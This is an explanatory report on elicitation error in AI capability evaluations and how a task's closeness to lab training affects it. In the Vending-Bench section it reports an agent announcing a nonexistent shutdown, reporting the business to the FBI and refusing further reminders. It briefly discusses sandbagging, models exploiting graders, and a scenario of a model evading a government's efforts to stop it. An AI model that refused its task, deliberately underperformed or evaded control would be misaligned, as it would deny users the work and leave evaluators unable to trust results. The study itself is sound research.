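# How closeness to a lab's training predicts elicitation error in AI evaluations

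## What elicitation error is and why it may depend on the task

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too, often to find out whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The result is usually a score, such as the share of tasks the model completed. That score can understate the model's ability if the evaluator worded the instructions badly, left out a useful tool or ended the attempt too soon. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show an ability it has, and elicitation error is the amount by which the score falls short of the model's ability because this work was not good enough.

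Elicitation error probably varies by task. Evaluators have some reason to expect little of it on tasks like those the developer trained the model for, and perhaps a great deal on unusual or long tasks. Knowing how developers make models and how evaluators test them helps explain why.

### How a model reaches the test

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network a very large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with a good answer, another question, or the sort of answer a careless person would write. Beth Barnes, who co-founded METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Daniel Filan in the interview *AI Evaluations with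 Beth Barnes* (2024) that underperformance is close to the default for a pretrained model, because it may imitate someone who gets things wrong even when it could get them right.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, either by writing example responses for it to imitate or by showing it pairs of responses with the better one labelled. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a common way to learn from such labels. The model makes attempts, and the developer adjusts it towards those that scored well. Developers also use RL on practical work, especially where a program can check the result, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. The training distribution consists of the tasks, tools and formats that a developer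 used in post-training, and how often each appeared. The paper also cites evidence that post-training has a fairly shallow effect compared with pretraining. If so, a model may have abilities from pretraining that post-training never taught it to use.

To test the model on anything beyond simple questions, the evaluator then places it inside a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with reasoning and a command, the scaffold executes the command on a computer and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. A program or a person then scores what the model produced. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks that a scaffold at least give the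 model room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can see, and some way of managing tasks too long for its working memory.

Something can go wrong at each of these points. METR gives the example of a scaffold that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions. Barnes mentions a subtler fault, in which the evaluator formats the text differently than the developer did in training, which makes the model look much less intelligent than it is.

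### The definition

Elicitation error can be written as

E = C(e) − S

where S is the score that the evaluator measured, e is a stated amount of elicitation effort, and C(e) is the score that the model could reach with that effort. If a model completes 20 of 100 tasks in the test, and would complete 45 with a better scaffold and a week of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), then E is 25 percentage points for that amount of effort.

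Errors of this size, and larger ones, do occur. *CyberSecEval 2* is a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In its first results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of vulnerability, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Shah and colleagues report that later researchers improved performance on the benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites a more general figure, from research in which elicitation helped a model about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

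S describes a test that somebody ran, but C(e) has no value until someone specifies e. Shah and colleagues point out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so there is no clear limit to how much elicitation an evaluator should do. It is therefore misleading to speak of a model's "true capability" as a fixed amount. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, argues that a published capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it is really a claim about one testing configuration. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* goes further and treats every benchmark score as an inference that presupposes some account of what being capable means.

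What counts as elicitation must also have a limit. With enough effort, an evaluator could write the solution into the prompt, and the score would then measure the evaluator's ability instead of the model's. Filan raised this worry with Barnes, who answered that evaluators should do all their elicitation on one set of tasks and take the score from a separate set. A prompt or scaffold that helps across many tasks is fair, since anyone could use it all the time, but help aimed at a single task needs more care.

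### Three choices of effort

The right value of e depends on whose use of the model we want to predict. An ordinary user types requests into the released product with all the developer's safeguards in place, so e is small and C(e) is modest. A skilled evaluator may well get more out of the model than this user would, in which case E is negative and the score overstates what the user will see. However, METR points out that a widely deployed model has many users trying many different approaches, and it is hard to put an upper bound on what their clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

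By contrast, a well-funded attacker who steals the weights can fine-tune the model so that it no longer refuses, train it on specialist data and pay for long runs. Shah and colleagues set e at roughly this level, as the amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill in elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2025, Barnes described the target as the maximum that is easily reachable, meaning the model without its safeguards and with any cheap improvement that somebody could add. To be cautious, an evaluator could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues consider this probably too conservative and leave the right amount as an open question.

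The effort may also be that of the developer six months later, with more post-training and better scaffolds. Estimating the result is partly a forecast, and METR has tried to make such forecasts by supplying the expected improvements by hand. When it tested an early version of GPT-4, the model browsed the web very poorly, but METR was confident that someone would soon build better browsing software. So a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons at the model's request, which let METR see whether the model would still fail at the next step. The model also wrote as if it could see text that was not there. METR corrected those mistakes because it expected training to remove them, and Barnes said in 2024 that training mostly had.

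Such guesses go out of date. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says that a developer probably cannot substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, and proposes repeating evaluations as scaffolding and post-training methods advance. Developers' own safety policies can be vague about how they allow for later enhancements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 25% for its description of this, and asked which enhancements and forecasts lay behind its "safety buffer".

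In an invented example, a model scores 20% on a test and would score 18% with an ordinary user, 45% with an attacker and 60% after six more months of work by its developer. The test's elicitation error is then −2, 25 or 40 points, depending on which of these three scores the measured score is compared with.

### What elicitation error is not

Sampling error is the error due to chance when the number of attempts is limited. A model that succeeds one time in fifty can easily fail twenty times in a row. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate what an evaluator can conclude about the underlying success rate from a given number of attempts and successes. They find that several widely cited reports of a missing ability rest on too few attempts to support the policy claims attached to them. More attempts narrow the confidence interval around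 the score, but they don't reduce elicitation error. If the scaffold cuts off half the instructions, a thousand attempts will precisely estimate how well the model performs without them, not how well it could perform with the full instructions.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is a separate problem. In 2024, Barnes thought it was implausible for the public models of the time.

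### The claim and where it comes from

This report examines the claim that elicitation error (E) depends on closeness to training, meaning how much an evaluation task resembles the training distribution in its subject, tools, length, feedback and the role it gives the model. If so, E should be small on tasks similar to those the developer trained the model on, and may be large on unusual tasks. E may also be large on long-running tasks, even when each step looks familiar.

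Barnes gave an early statement of this idea in the 2024 interview. Filan asked whether some kinds of task are harder to evaluate than others, and she listed several, including tasks that need scarce experts and tasks that involve crime. She said that how much to worry about elicitation depends partly on the question, "How far is this from what labs are naturally training their models to do?" If someone asks an assistant to help debug some code, she would expect the model to more or less do its best. If the task is very long-running and looks somewhat nefarious, she said, the model might decline to help or say that a language model cannot do such things.

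She offered this expectation in passing, without measurements. Her two examples also differ in several ways, since one is short, harmless and common and the other is long, suspicious-looking and rare. The failures she described involve refusal, which explains why looking nefarious would matter but not why length would. She addressed length in the 2025 interview, saying that RL on long tasks costs more and teaches less efficiently, so models will generally be better trained for short ones.

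That argument is primarily about scores, and a low score doesn't always mean a large elicitation error. A model may do badly on long tasks because it never acquired the ability, in which case S and C(e) are both low and there is little elicitation error. The claim about elicitation error requires that the model has the ability, or could reach it with a stated effort, and that the test missed it. This distinction blurs when e includes fine-tuning, since a modest amount of further training might bring out an old skill or teach a new one. A low score on an unfamiliar task is therefore no evidence for the claim until someone has put in the effort and seen the score rise.

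A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also suspected that evaluators under-elicit models on messy real-world tasks whose objectives are hard to check. The commenter had seen agents make basic errors in VendingBench, where a model runs a simulated vending business, and in AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals in public. Such errors were far less common when the commenter coded with Claude Code, a tool with better scaffolding and more RL behind it, but the commenter found the difference hard to quantify.

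In at least one case, elicitation error was large even though the task was probably close to developers' training. KernelBench asks models to write faster versions of the low-level code on which machine learning runs. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that the leaderboard showed speedups of about 1% to 5%, but that after a METR researcher spent four weeks on elicitation, the models could roughly double the speed. So closeness to training cannot be the only factor, and evaluators still need to work on elicitation when the subject is familiar. There were also few cases to draw on when Barnes first spoke. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) observed that researchers knew of only a few natural elicitation failures, which made the problem hard to study systematically without artificial examples.

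### Why it matters most when the claim is that a model cannot

An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by finding one setup in which it succeeds. If the success was genuine, the model can do at least as well under any effort that includes the same methods, and a better scaffold could only strengthen the finding.

A rule-out claim states that a model lacks an ability at some level. It has the form C(e) < T, where T is the threshold at which the ability would become a concern. The evaluator has measured S, and since C(e) = S + E, the claim holds only if

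E < T − S

The claim therefore holds only if the elicitation error is smaller than the gap between the threshold and the measured score. With a threshold of 50%, the gap for the invented model from before, which scored 20%, is 30 points. The evaluator can rule out the ability for the attacker, where the error was 25 points, but not for the developer in six months, where it was 40. An evaluator who ignored E would call the model safely below the threshold in both cases.

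Dependence on the task makes this worse, because the abilities people most want to rule out tend to appear in unusual, long-running work. Barnes's example is a model that tries to keep itself running on servers rented through criminal groups while a government tries to stop it. She said the most realistic test of such a threat might take several weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Developers have little commercial reason to train models to do this, and some reason to train them not to. If the claim is right, E is largest where it would most undermine a rule-out claim. Automating AI research, which also worries METR, may be a partial exception because so much of that research consists of writing code.

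Some researchers conclude that evaluations cannot support rule-out claims. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, since further training, new scaffolds or new ways of using a model could always let it succeed where it failed before. This objection seems right for claims that leave the amount of effort, e, open, but it has less force against a claim about a stated amount. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model cannot do serious harm in cyberspace. It asks for a written record of the elicitation, independent review of that record and the transcripts, and thresholds conservative enough to allow for some error.

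Experience with GPT-4 modestly supports the more hopeful view. Before its release, METR forecast how soon the public would get the model to do things that METR's own testers had thought impossible, and the surprises were at the low end of the forecast. Even so, Barnes did not think anyone had good evidence of upper bounds on what models can do. She would be more reassured if a model, even after fine-tuning on examples, failed to learn a skill that a dangerous task plainly requires, such as recognising when a strategy is not working. But as far as she could tell, models given a reasonably large set of examples usually end up doing about as well as people.

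## Why familiar tasks should show ability and unusual ones may not

Barnes expected a model to show its full ability at debugging, but perhaps not on a long, unusual task. Several features of how developers train models could explain the difference. Some cause elicitation error by hiding an ability the model has, but others don't, because they leave the model without the ability.

### Two tasks for one model

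Suppose an evaluator gives the same model two jobs. In the first, it has to fix a failing test in a software project. The model runs the test, reads the error message, opens the file named there and finds a function that mishandles empty lists. It changes two lines and runs the tests again. One still fails, so it makes another change, sees all the tests pass and submits its work. This takes perhaps 20 steps, and after nearly every one the model can see from the output whether it is getting closer.

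The other job is to run a shop for several months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches for suppliers, emails them, orders products, waits a few days for delivery, has the machine stocked, sets prices and collects the cash. For physical tasks, it sends instructions to a second AI agent that stands in for a worker on site. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use around 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

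No single step in Vending-Bench is hard. A person with no preparation finished with $844 after five hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model Backlund and Petersson tested, averaged $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a longer, messier version that lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who act against the agent's interests. In a talk titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) compared the benchmark's 2,000 turns with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks he listed, and asked whether the enthusiasm about AI coding carries over to work of this kind.

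### RL has already searched the trained tasks

Using RL to train a model to make failing tests pass is in effect a search for behaviour that makes them pass. If the model sometimes submits its work without running the tests, those attempts fail more often, so training makes the habit rarer. By the time an evaluator asks the model to fix a similar bug, the developer has already done much of the elicitation, probably with far more computing power than the evaluator has available.

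Redwood Research makes a related argument about models that developers train to follow any instruction. If a tendency lowers a model's performance in a dangerous-capability test and also shows up during training, then training will probably remove it. A tendency that appears only in the test can remain. Redwood is mainly concerned with models that deliberately underperform, but the argument also applies to unintentional bad habits. Training on thousands of coding tasks will soon remove a habit that lowers the model's scores on them, but it won't penalise a habit that only matters when running a shop.

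Even on familiar tasks, the search can only reinforce what the model tries. A developer who samples 100 attempts has an 87% chance of seeing a good strategy that turns up in one attempt out of 50, but only a 1% chance if it turns up in one out of 10,000. Human examples don't always supply the missing strategy, because the best one for a model may be one that people wouldn't think of. Redwood notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. This may partly explain why elicitation helped so much on KernelBench.

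For the shop, the developer may have done no such search. The search would also be expensive, as Barnes pointed out about long tasks in general. If one attempt at fixing a bug takes 50,000 tokens, which is only a guess, a single run of Vending-Bench uses as many tokens as 500 attempts. A developer with a fixed budget could test far fewer strategies for running a shop, and would take longer to find out which worked.

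### Developers train for what sells

Companies put most of this effort into work that customers pay for. A commenter on the LessWrong post about an AI overhang doubted that Anthropic had trained its models as hard on running shops or operating a computer through its screen as on coding, which earned the company a lot of money. The commenter also guessed that the scaffolds for Vending-Bench and AI Village had taken less than a tenth of the working hours that went into Claude Code. Developers may also fit a model to a particular product. The commenter had the impression that Anthropic had aimed some of its post-training at the tools in Cursor, a popular code editor, and that this made its models much better there than OpenAI's until GPT-5 came out.

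These are an outsider's guesses from 2025, but the general idea is plausible. An evaluator who tests bug fixing benefits from the years of work and money that others have put into prompts, tools and training for that job, while one who tests shopkeeping has to do most of that work alone.

The tasks that labs have commercial reasons to train on can change, however. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulated vending business with several other simulated businesses from the same year, which cover supermarkets and online shops. One of these, StoreBench, is meant for training agents as well as testing them. If developers train on environments like this, running a shop will move closer to the training distribution, and evaluators who still call it unusual will be wrong.

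### Assistant habits with nobody to assist

Chat training prepares a model to work with a person who reads each reply. An assistant can often help by asking before it does something drastic, or by handing over a draft for the user to finish. In an evaluation with no user, the same habits can waste the whole run.

METR's elicitation guidelines list many habits that can make a model fail a task. A model may wait for approval, or try to ask a human for clarification when it has no way to. It may assume someone else is doing part of the task, or write instructions for a person instead of doing the work. It may also do an easier version of the task and stop with most of its token budget left. METR thinks evaluators can usually fix these habits with a little training or a better scaffold, and shouldn't count them as limits on what the model can do, though it calls its recommendations "somewhat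 informed and reasoned guesses". If METR is right, these habits cause elicitation error in the strict sense.

They do little harm to the model's performance on the failing test. Developers of coding agents want an agent to keep going until the tests pass, and it is obvious when the job is done. Running the shop has no such endpoint, so the agent has to find its own next task every day.

Backlund and Petersson's scaffold tried to prevent early stopping by sending an automatic reminder to continue whenever the agent didn't use a tool, but this did not always help. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, searched for a support team, and then wrote to an executive team to announce that the business had closed. Asking someone senior for help is sensible in an office, but neither team existed here. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, the model wrote to the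 FBI to report a financial crime, and it answered later reminders by refusing to go on.

Other agents became passive. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, it did not sell more and appeared to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Those models date from early 2025, but *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online store, also found that agents may gradually stop acting. Passivity is hard to interpret because it is a failure of elicitation if the agent has learned to leave the next move to a user, but not if the agent can't work out a good next move.

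### Unfamiliar tools and formats

A model fixing a bug uses a command line and a file editor, which are close to the tools developers train models with. Vending-Bench gave its agent less common tools, including three ways to store notes and separate commands for directing a worker on site.

In o3-mini's worst run, the model stopped issuing commands in the required format. It wrote in prose that it was advancing to the next day, was reminded to use its tools, and wrote much the same thing again. This went on for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. The model had issued commands correctly earlier in the run, so it clearly had the ability. A scaffold that detected the pattern and restated the format might well have got the run going again, which makes this one of the more convincing cases of elicitation error on an unusual task.

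A model that has a tool may not use it well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day and never read one back. After each visit, however, it asked the on-site agent what the agent had done, while other models generally gave the agent an instruction and did not follow up. A developer who had trained a model on this setup would probably have reinforced these follow-up questions.

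Odd formats can't explain every mistake, because agents still make them when the tools are more ordinary. Shi and colleagues ran current models in an existing scaffold called Pi, connected through a widely used standard for giving models tools. The agents mostly issued valid commands, but they asked for stock they did not have or sent staff on visits that cost more than they earned. In one DeepSeek V4.1 Flash run, a machine earned 5 yuan of gross profit between visits on consecutive days, and each visit cost 35 yuan.

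### Long runs

Every model has a context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In a long task, the scaffold has to drop or summarise parts of the run's record once it no longer fits. Fixing a small bug rarely raises this problem. In Vending-Bench, the agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so anything older was lost unless the agent had saved it and later looked it up.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing input could not be the only cause of the failures. They compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

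This comparison mostly tests whether models get confused as the text they read grows longer. It is less informative about forgetting, because an agent starts losing old messages only after its memory is full, and if it lost something important, we would expect it to fail some weeks later. A more useful experiment here gave GPT-4o mini agents memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. If forgetting were the main problem, more memory should have helped. But the experiment used a single weak model with five runs per setting, and the results varied a lot.

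Long runs also give small errors more chances to do harm. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and catches nine out of ten of them. The chance that a run of n steps contains no uncaught mistake is then

(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)ⁿ = 0.999ⁿ

which is 98% for the 20 steps of the bug fix and about 14% for 2,000 steps in the shop. Now suppose that a better scaffold helps the agent catch half of the mistakes it used to miss. The chances rise to 99% and 37%. If the score is the share of runs without an uncaught mistake, the same weakness in the scaffold causes an elicitation error of 1 point on the short task and 23 points on the long one. So length can increase elicitation error even when each step looks familiar. There is a limit to this, since at 20,000 steps both scores would be close to zero and the better scaffold would make no visible difference.

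Real mistakes are not independent, and a shop can survive some of them. The important quantity in Vending-Bench seems to be how often the agent recovers. Trouble usually began when the main agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of their expected delivery date. The agent on site reported nothing to stock, and the main agent treated this as a crisis when it could have waited for the email announcing the delivery. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of unproductive messages, when it noticed that the email had come after its attempt to stock the machine.

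### Outcomes that are hard to check

When a model tries to fix code that fails a test, the developer finds out in seconds whether the test now passes. The simulated shop also produces a clear number, but only after thousands of actions, and it is difficult to tell which of them made the money. The agent also never learns some of the relevant facts, such as how many customers in AutoVend wanted a product that had run out. So even a developer willing to train on simulated shops would get a weaker signal from each attempt than from coding tasks.

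AI Village, whose agents operate their computers largely through the screen, is even harder to train for, because somebody has to judge whether the agents did well. Redwood Research points out that if human graders can't tell a model's best work from something worse, training on their judgements won't remove the underperformance, and the model may learn to exploit the graders' mistakes. This might not matter until models are well beyond human level, because graders can spend a week examining something an agent did in five minutes. But a developer could hardly afford to do that for every attempt.

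Assistant habits and unfamiliar formats mostly hide ability that the model already has. If the model lacked training attempts or clear feedback on a task, it may just as easily never have acquired the ability. Failure on a long run can have either explanation. An agent that gets confused while running a business over many months may need only a reminder, or it may be unable to keep track of the business for that long.

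### The argument over an AI overhang

This distinction was central to a 2025 dispute on LessWrong about AI overhang, meaning ability that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. Gabriel Alfour, whose post began the discussion, argued that companies create an overhang by moving on to the next generation of models before they understand the current one. He said that most of GPT-3's now-known abilities were still unknown when it came out. He thought that today's best models also had a lot of untapped ability, so safety policies that rely on evaluations could react much too late.

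One commenter's best guess was that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. The commenter thought RL had drawn out much of the easily reached ability, and should have done a decent job on the kinds of tasks developers train on, at least when the evaluator allows similar compute. The commenter accepted that models might be under-elicited on messier tasks, and proposed that results on trained tasks could roughly bound the shortfall.

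One comment gave reasons for attributing the errors in two messy tasks, Vending-Bench and AI Village, largely to weak elicitation. Claude Code hands parts of a job to other agents, which helps it keep track of the original task, and the same technique might help a model run a shop. The comment also quoted Anthropic's report on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. Anthropic thought many of the model's mistakes were "very likely the result of the model needing additional scaffolding", meaning clearer prompts and better business tools. The commenter was less confident about AI Village than about Vending-Bench, because using a computer through a screen is awkward for a model and takes many tokens, and more effort might not help as much.

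Another commenter replied that models are generally worse at operating a computer than at coding, so seeing more errors in AI Village than in Claude Code is little evidence that AI Village elicits ability badly. The same probably goes for Project Vend. This seems right, because comparing error rates between two different jobs can't show how much of the difference comes from the setup. The commenter still expected Claude Code to elicit more of the model's ability, because a leading company had spent so much more on it.

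Alfour took a broader position, replying that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, but that people consistently underestimated it. He thought that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brought large gains, and that most of coding agents' advantage came from scaffolding. A sceptic answered that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, with little more than a command line, compared with 74% in a stronger setup. If those figures are comparable, using a very basic scaffold lowered the score by only 7 points on a task close to training.

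Another sceptic asked what useful thing current models could do that nobody was eliciting. Alfour listed methods, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding, but did not name any tasks when the sceptic asked again. He argued that people will know much more in three years about how to use today's models, just as they now know more about older ones, so a failure to think of examples today means little. The sceptic had watched models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar codebases, and thought they weren't intelligent enough. A perfect prompt for one task might help, but then some of the intelligence would come from the person who wrote it.

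Alfour is probably right that people will find new ways to get more out of existing models, as METR's researcher did on KernelBench. But he does not say how much effort this would take, so no failed attempt to find hidden ability could be evidence against his claim. The claim also fits poorly with the idea that closeness to training matters, because if models have much untapped ability everywhere, evaluators should expect large elicitation errors on familiar tasks too.

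The comments on Project Vend and Vending-Bench make a more specific, testable claim. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) provides further cases from real shops. It describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents make all the business decisions and people can restock the machines for a fee. But settling the dispute would require running the same model in the same shop with and without better elicitation.

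### Missing skill as the rival explanation

Models may instead do badly on unusual tasks because they are less able to do them. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict text would do better on common tasks and common answers, even where frequency should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding procedure was the same. This suggests that the model had not fully learned the procedure and was partly guessing what the text said.

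The same group later tested o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. They reported in 2024 that it did far better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Much of the earlier weakness had disappeared with more training and reasoning, though o1 still did better on common cases than on rare ones. Whether the weakness that disappeared had been missing skill or elicitation error depends on the effort e in the definition. GPT-4 lacked the skill for an attacker who could only write prompts, but a developer with another year of post-training may have been able to elicit it from something close to GPT-4.

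Results with current models on simulated businesses are also open to both readings. The best setup in *MerchantBench*, out of eight models and two scaffolds, ended with 27.3% of the average final assets of the human participants. If H is the human score, the model's shortfall has two parts:

H − S = [H − C(e)] + [C(e) − S]

The first bracket is missing skill and the second is elicitation error. With H set at 100, S is 27.3, so the two must add up to 72.7. The benchmark measures only this total, so elicitation error could be near zero, account for the entire gap, or even exceed the gap if the model can beat the human participants.

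AutoVend gives more detail but doesn't separate the two either. In it, an agent manages 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Shi and colleagues compared five models against a fixed set of rules based on textbook stock-control methods. They ran each model three times in one simulated world with the same scaffold.

| | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
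|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Fixed rules | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

All 15 runs made money, but only the three by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules. Those three runs show that a model can beat the rules with this scaffold. The other four models may have lacked the skill, but the scaffold may also have suited them less well, especially if GPT-6.1 Sol's developer happened to train on something similar.

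The individual mistakes are just as ambiguous. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put four units of a product into each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units in total. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent then sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests, although it could have recorded the lesson in a permanent notebook. The model may be poor at learning from experience, which would be missing skill. Or a line in the prompt telling it to record every rejected request might have fixed the problem, which would make the mistake elicitation error.

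A simple way to find out would be to let the agent write and run a program like the fixed rules, which would turn part of the unusual task into a familiar one. The rules use only information that the agents could also see, and their methods are decades old, so a model with good coding skills could probably write a similar program if asked. If the weaker models then caught up with the rules, much of their shortfall would have been elicitation error. If they still fell behind, a missing skill would be a more plausible explanation. Shi and colleagues propose further tests in which the agent has to check the state of its stock explicitly or keep its policy changes from one day to the next.

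Without such a test, distance from training is a reason to be less certain about elicitation error, not to assume that it is large. On the failing test, the developer's own training gives the evaluator some reason to think the score is close to what the model can do. The evaluator has no such reason for the shop, where a score of 20% might come from a model that could reach 25% with more effort, or from one that could reach 70%. Adding 30 points to every score on an unusual task would overrate the models that can't do it and still underrate some of those that can.

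## Judging how close a task is to a lab's training

Developers rarely publish what they trained a model on, so outside evaluators usually have to infer closeness from other evidence. It helps to compare the task with the training one feature at a time:

1. Kind of work. Does the developer train models in this subject?
2. Tools and interface. Has the model practised with tools like these?
3. Length of run. Does the task take many more steps than a typical training attempt?
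4. Automatic checking. Can a program tell whether the model succeeded?
5. Role. Does the model help a user or act alone, and does the developer encourage that role?

For each feature compared, the evaluator can describe the task by reading it, but describing the lab's training takes more guesswork. The evidence about training is much better for some features than for others.

### Kind of work

The most direct public evidence is reporting on the RL environments that labs buy. An RL environment is a place where a model practises, such as a copy of a code repository or website, together with the actions the model can take there. Each task has a prompt and a grader, usually a program, that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that sell environments, leading labs and newer labs for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

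They found that maths and coding came first, and that demand was growing for office work such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. One example of an environment is a code repository where the model has to fix a bug so that failing tests pass. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, a lab that buys 5,000 tasks in one subject spends $1 million to $10 million, which suggests serious interest in that subject.

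This evidence is better at showing that a subject is close to a lab's training than that it is far from it. If several sellers say that labs buy bug-fixing tasks, the labs very probably train on them, but a lab may also have built its own tasks on a subject that no seller mentions. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs were building substantially more tasks themselves, and one reason to do so is to keep training priorities secret. Sellers also have an incentive to describe the market as growing, and they don't always know what a lab does with their product.

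Reports of total spending are too imprecise to show how much training a subject received. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that it would grow three to five times into 2026. The first figure describes a plan and the second is an estimate of existing contracts, so they may not conflict, but neither shows how a lab divided its training between subjects.

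Developers also publish studies of how people use their models. For the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat website, Claude.ai, and from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. OpenAI has published a study of ChatGPT use. Such studies are good evidence of what customers want, but only indirect evidence of what developers train on. A developer has a reason to train for popular uses and may be able to build training tasks from user data. But it may also train heavily on something few customers ask for if the answers are easy to check.

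Usage can change for reasons unrelated to training. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai, partly because coding moved from the website to Claude Code. The fall on Claude.ai therefore does not show that Anthropic was training its models less on code. Over a similar period, coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai traffic, partly because of school holidays, and a Super Bowl advertising campaign brought in many new users. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also changed its sampling and introduced a new classifier, which makes comparisons over time even harder.

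### Tools and interface

A developer's products are good evidence of which tools its models were trained to use. For example, a company that sells a coding agent with a command line has a strong reason to train its models to use one.

Environments for office work vary more. In some, the model operates software through commands. In others, it controls a web browser, or sees screenshots and clicks on them. Practice with one may not carry over to another. In Barber and Denain's example of a copied Airbnb site, the model receives a structured description of the page, so it might not learn to find a button in an image.

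The quality of these copies varies too. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee put the price of a good copy of a product as complex as Slack at about $300,000. A lab researcher complained that many copies are too buggy to be useful. A report that a lab trains on "computer use" is therefore fairly weak evidence that its model has practised with the interface used in a particular test.

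System cards and launch tables can help evaluators judge how close a task is to a lab's training. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, and it often describes the tools the model had during testing. A launch table compares the new model with its rivals on a set of benchmarks. A benchmark that appears in one launch after another is probably close to training in subject and format, because the developer's staff are trying to raise the score. They may also be able to train on something very similar. Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of environments, has offered bounties for ones based on prominent benchmarks. However, neither system cards nor launch tables list the training tasks, and developers have an incentive to leave out of a launch table any test on which their model does badly.

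### Length of run

There is less public evidence about task length. Barber and Denain's interviewees described growing interest in longer tasks, and one founder called them "the future direction", which suggests that most training tasks were still fairly short. Usage studies don't help much, because a long job can look like many short ones. Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each call as a distinct task.

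How often a model already solves a task is a more useful clue, since RL usually teaches it little if every attempt fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves about 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested that a lab might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

A developer can't easily train a model on complete runs of tasks that are far too long for it to finish. If the previous model in a series never completed tasks of a certain length, its successor probably began training with little practice at them. This is only a rough guide, since a developer can give credit for partial progress or train on pieces of the task, and the successor may start to succeed during training.

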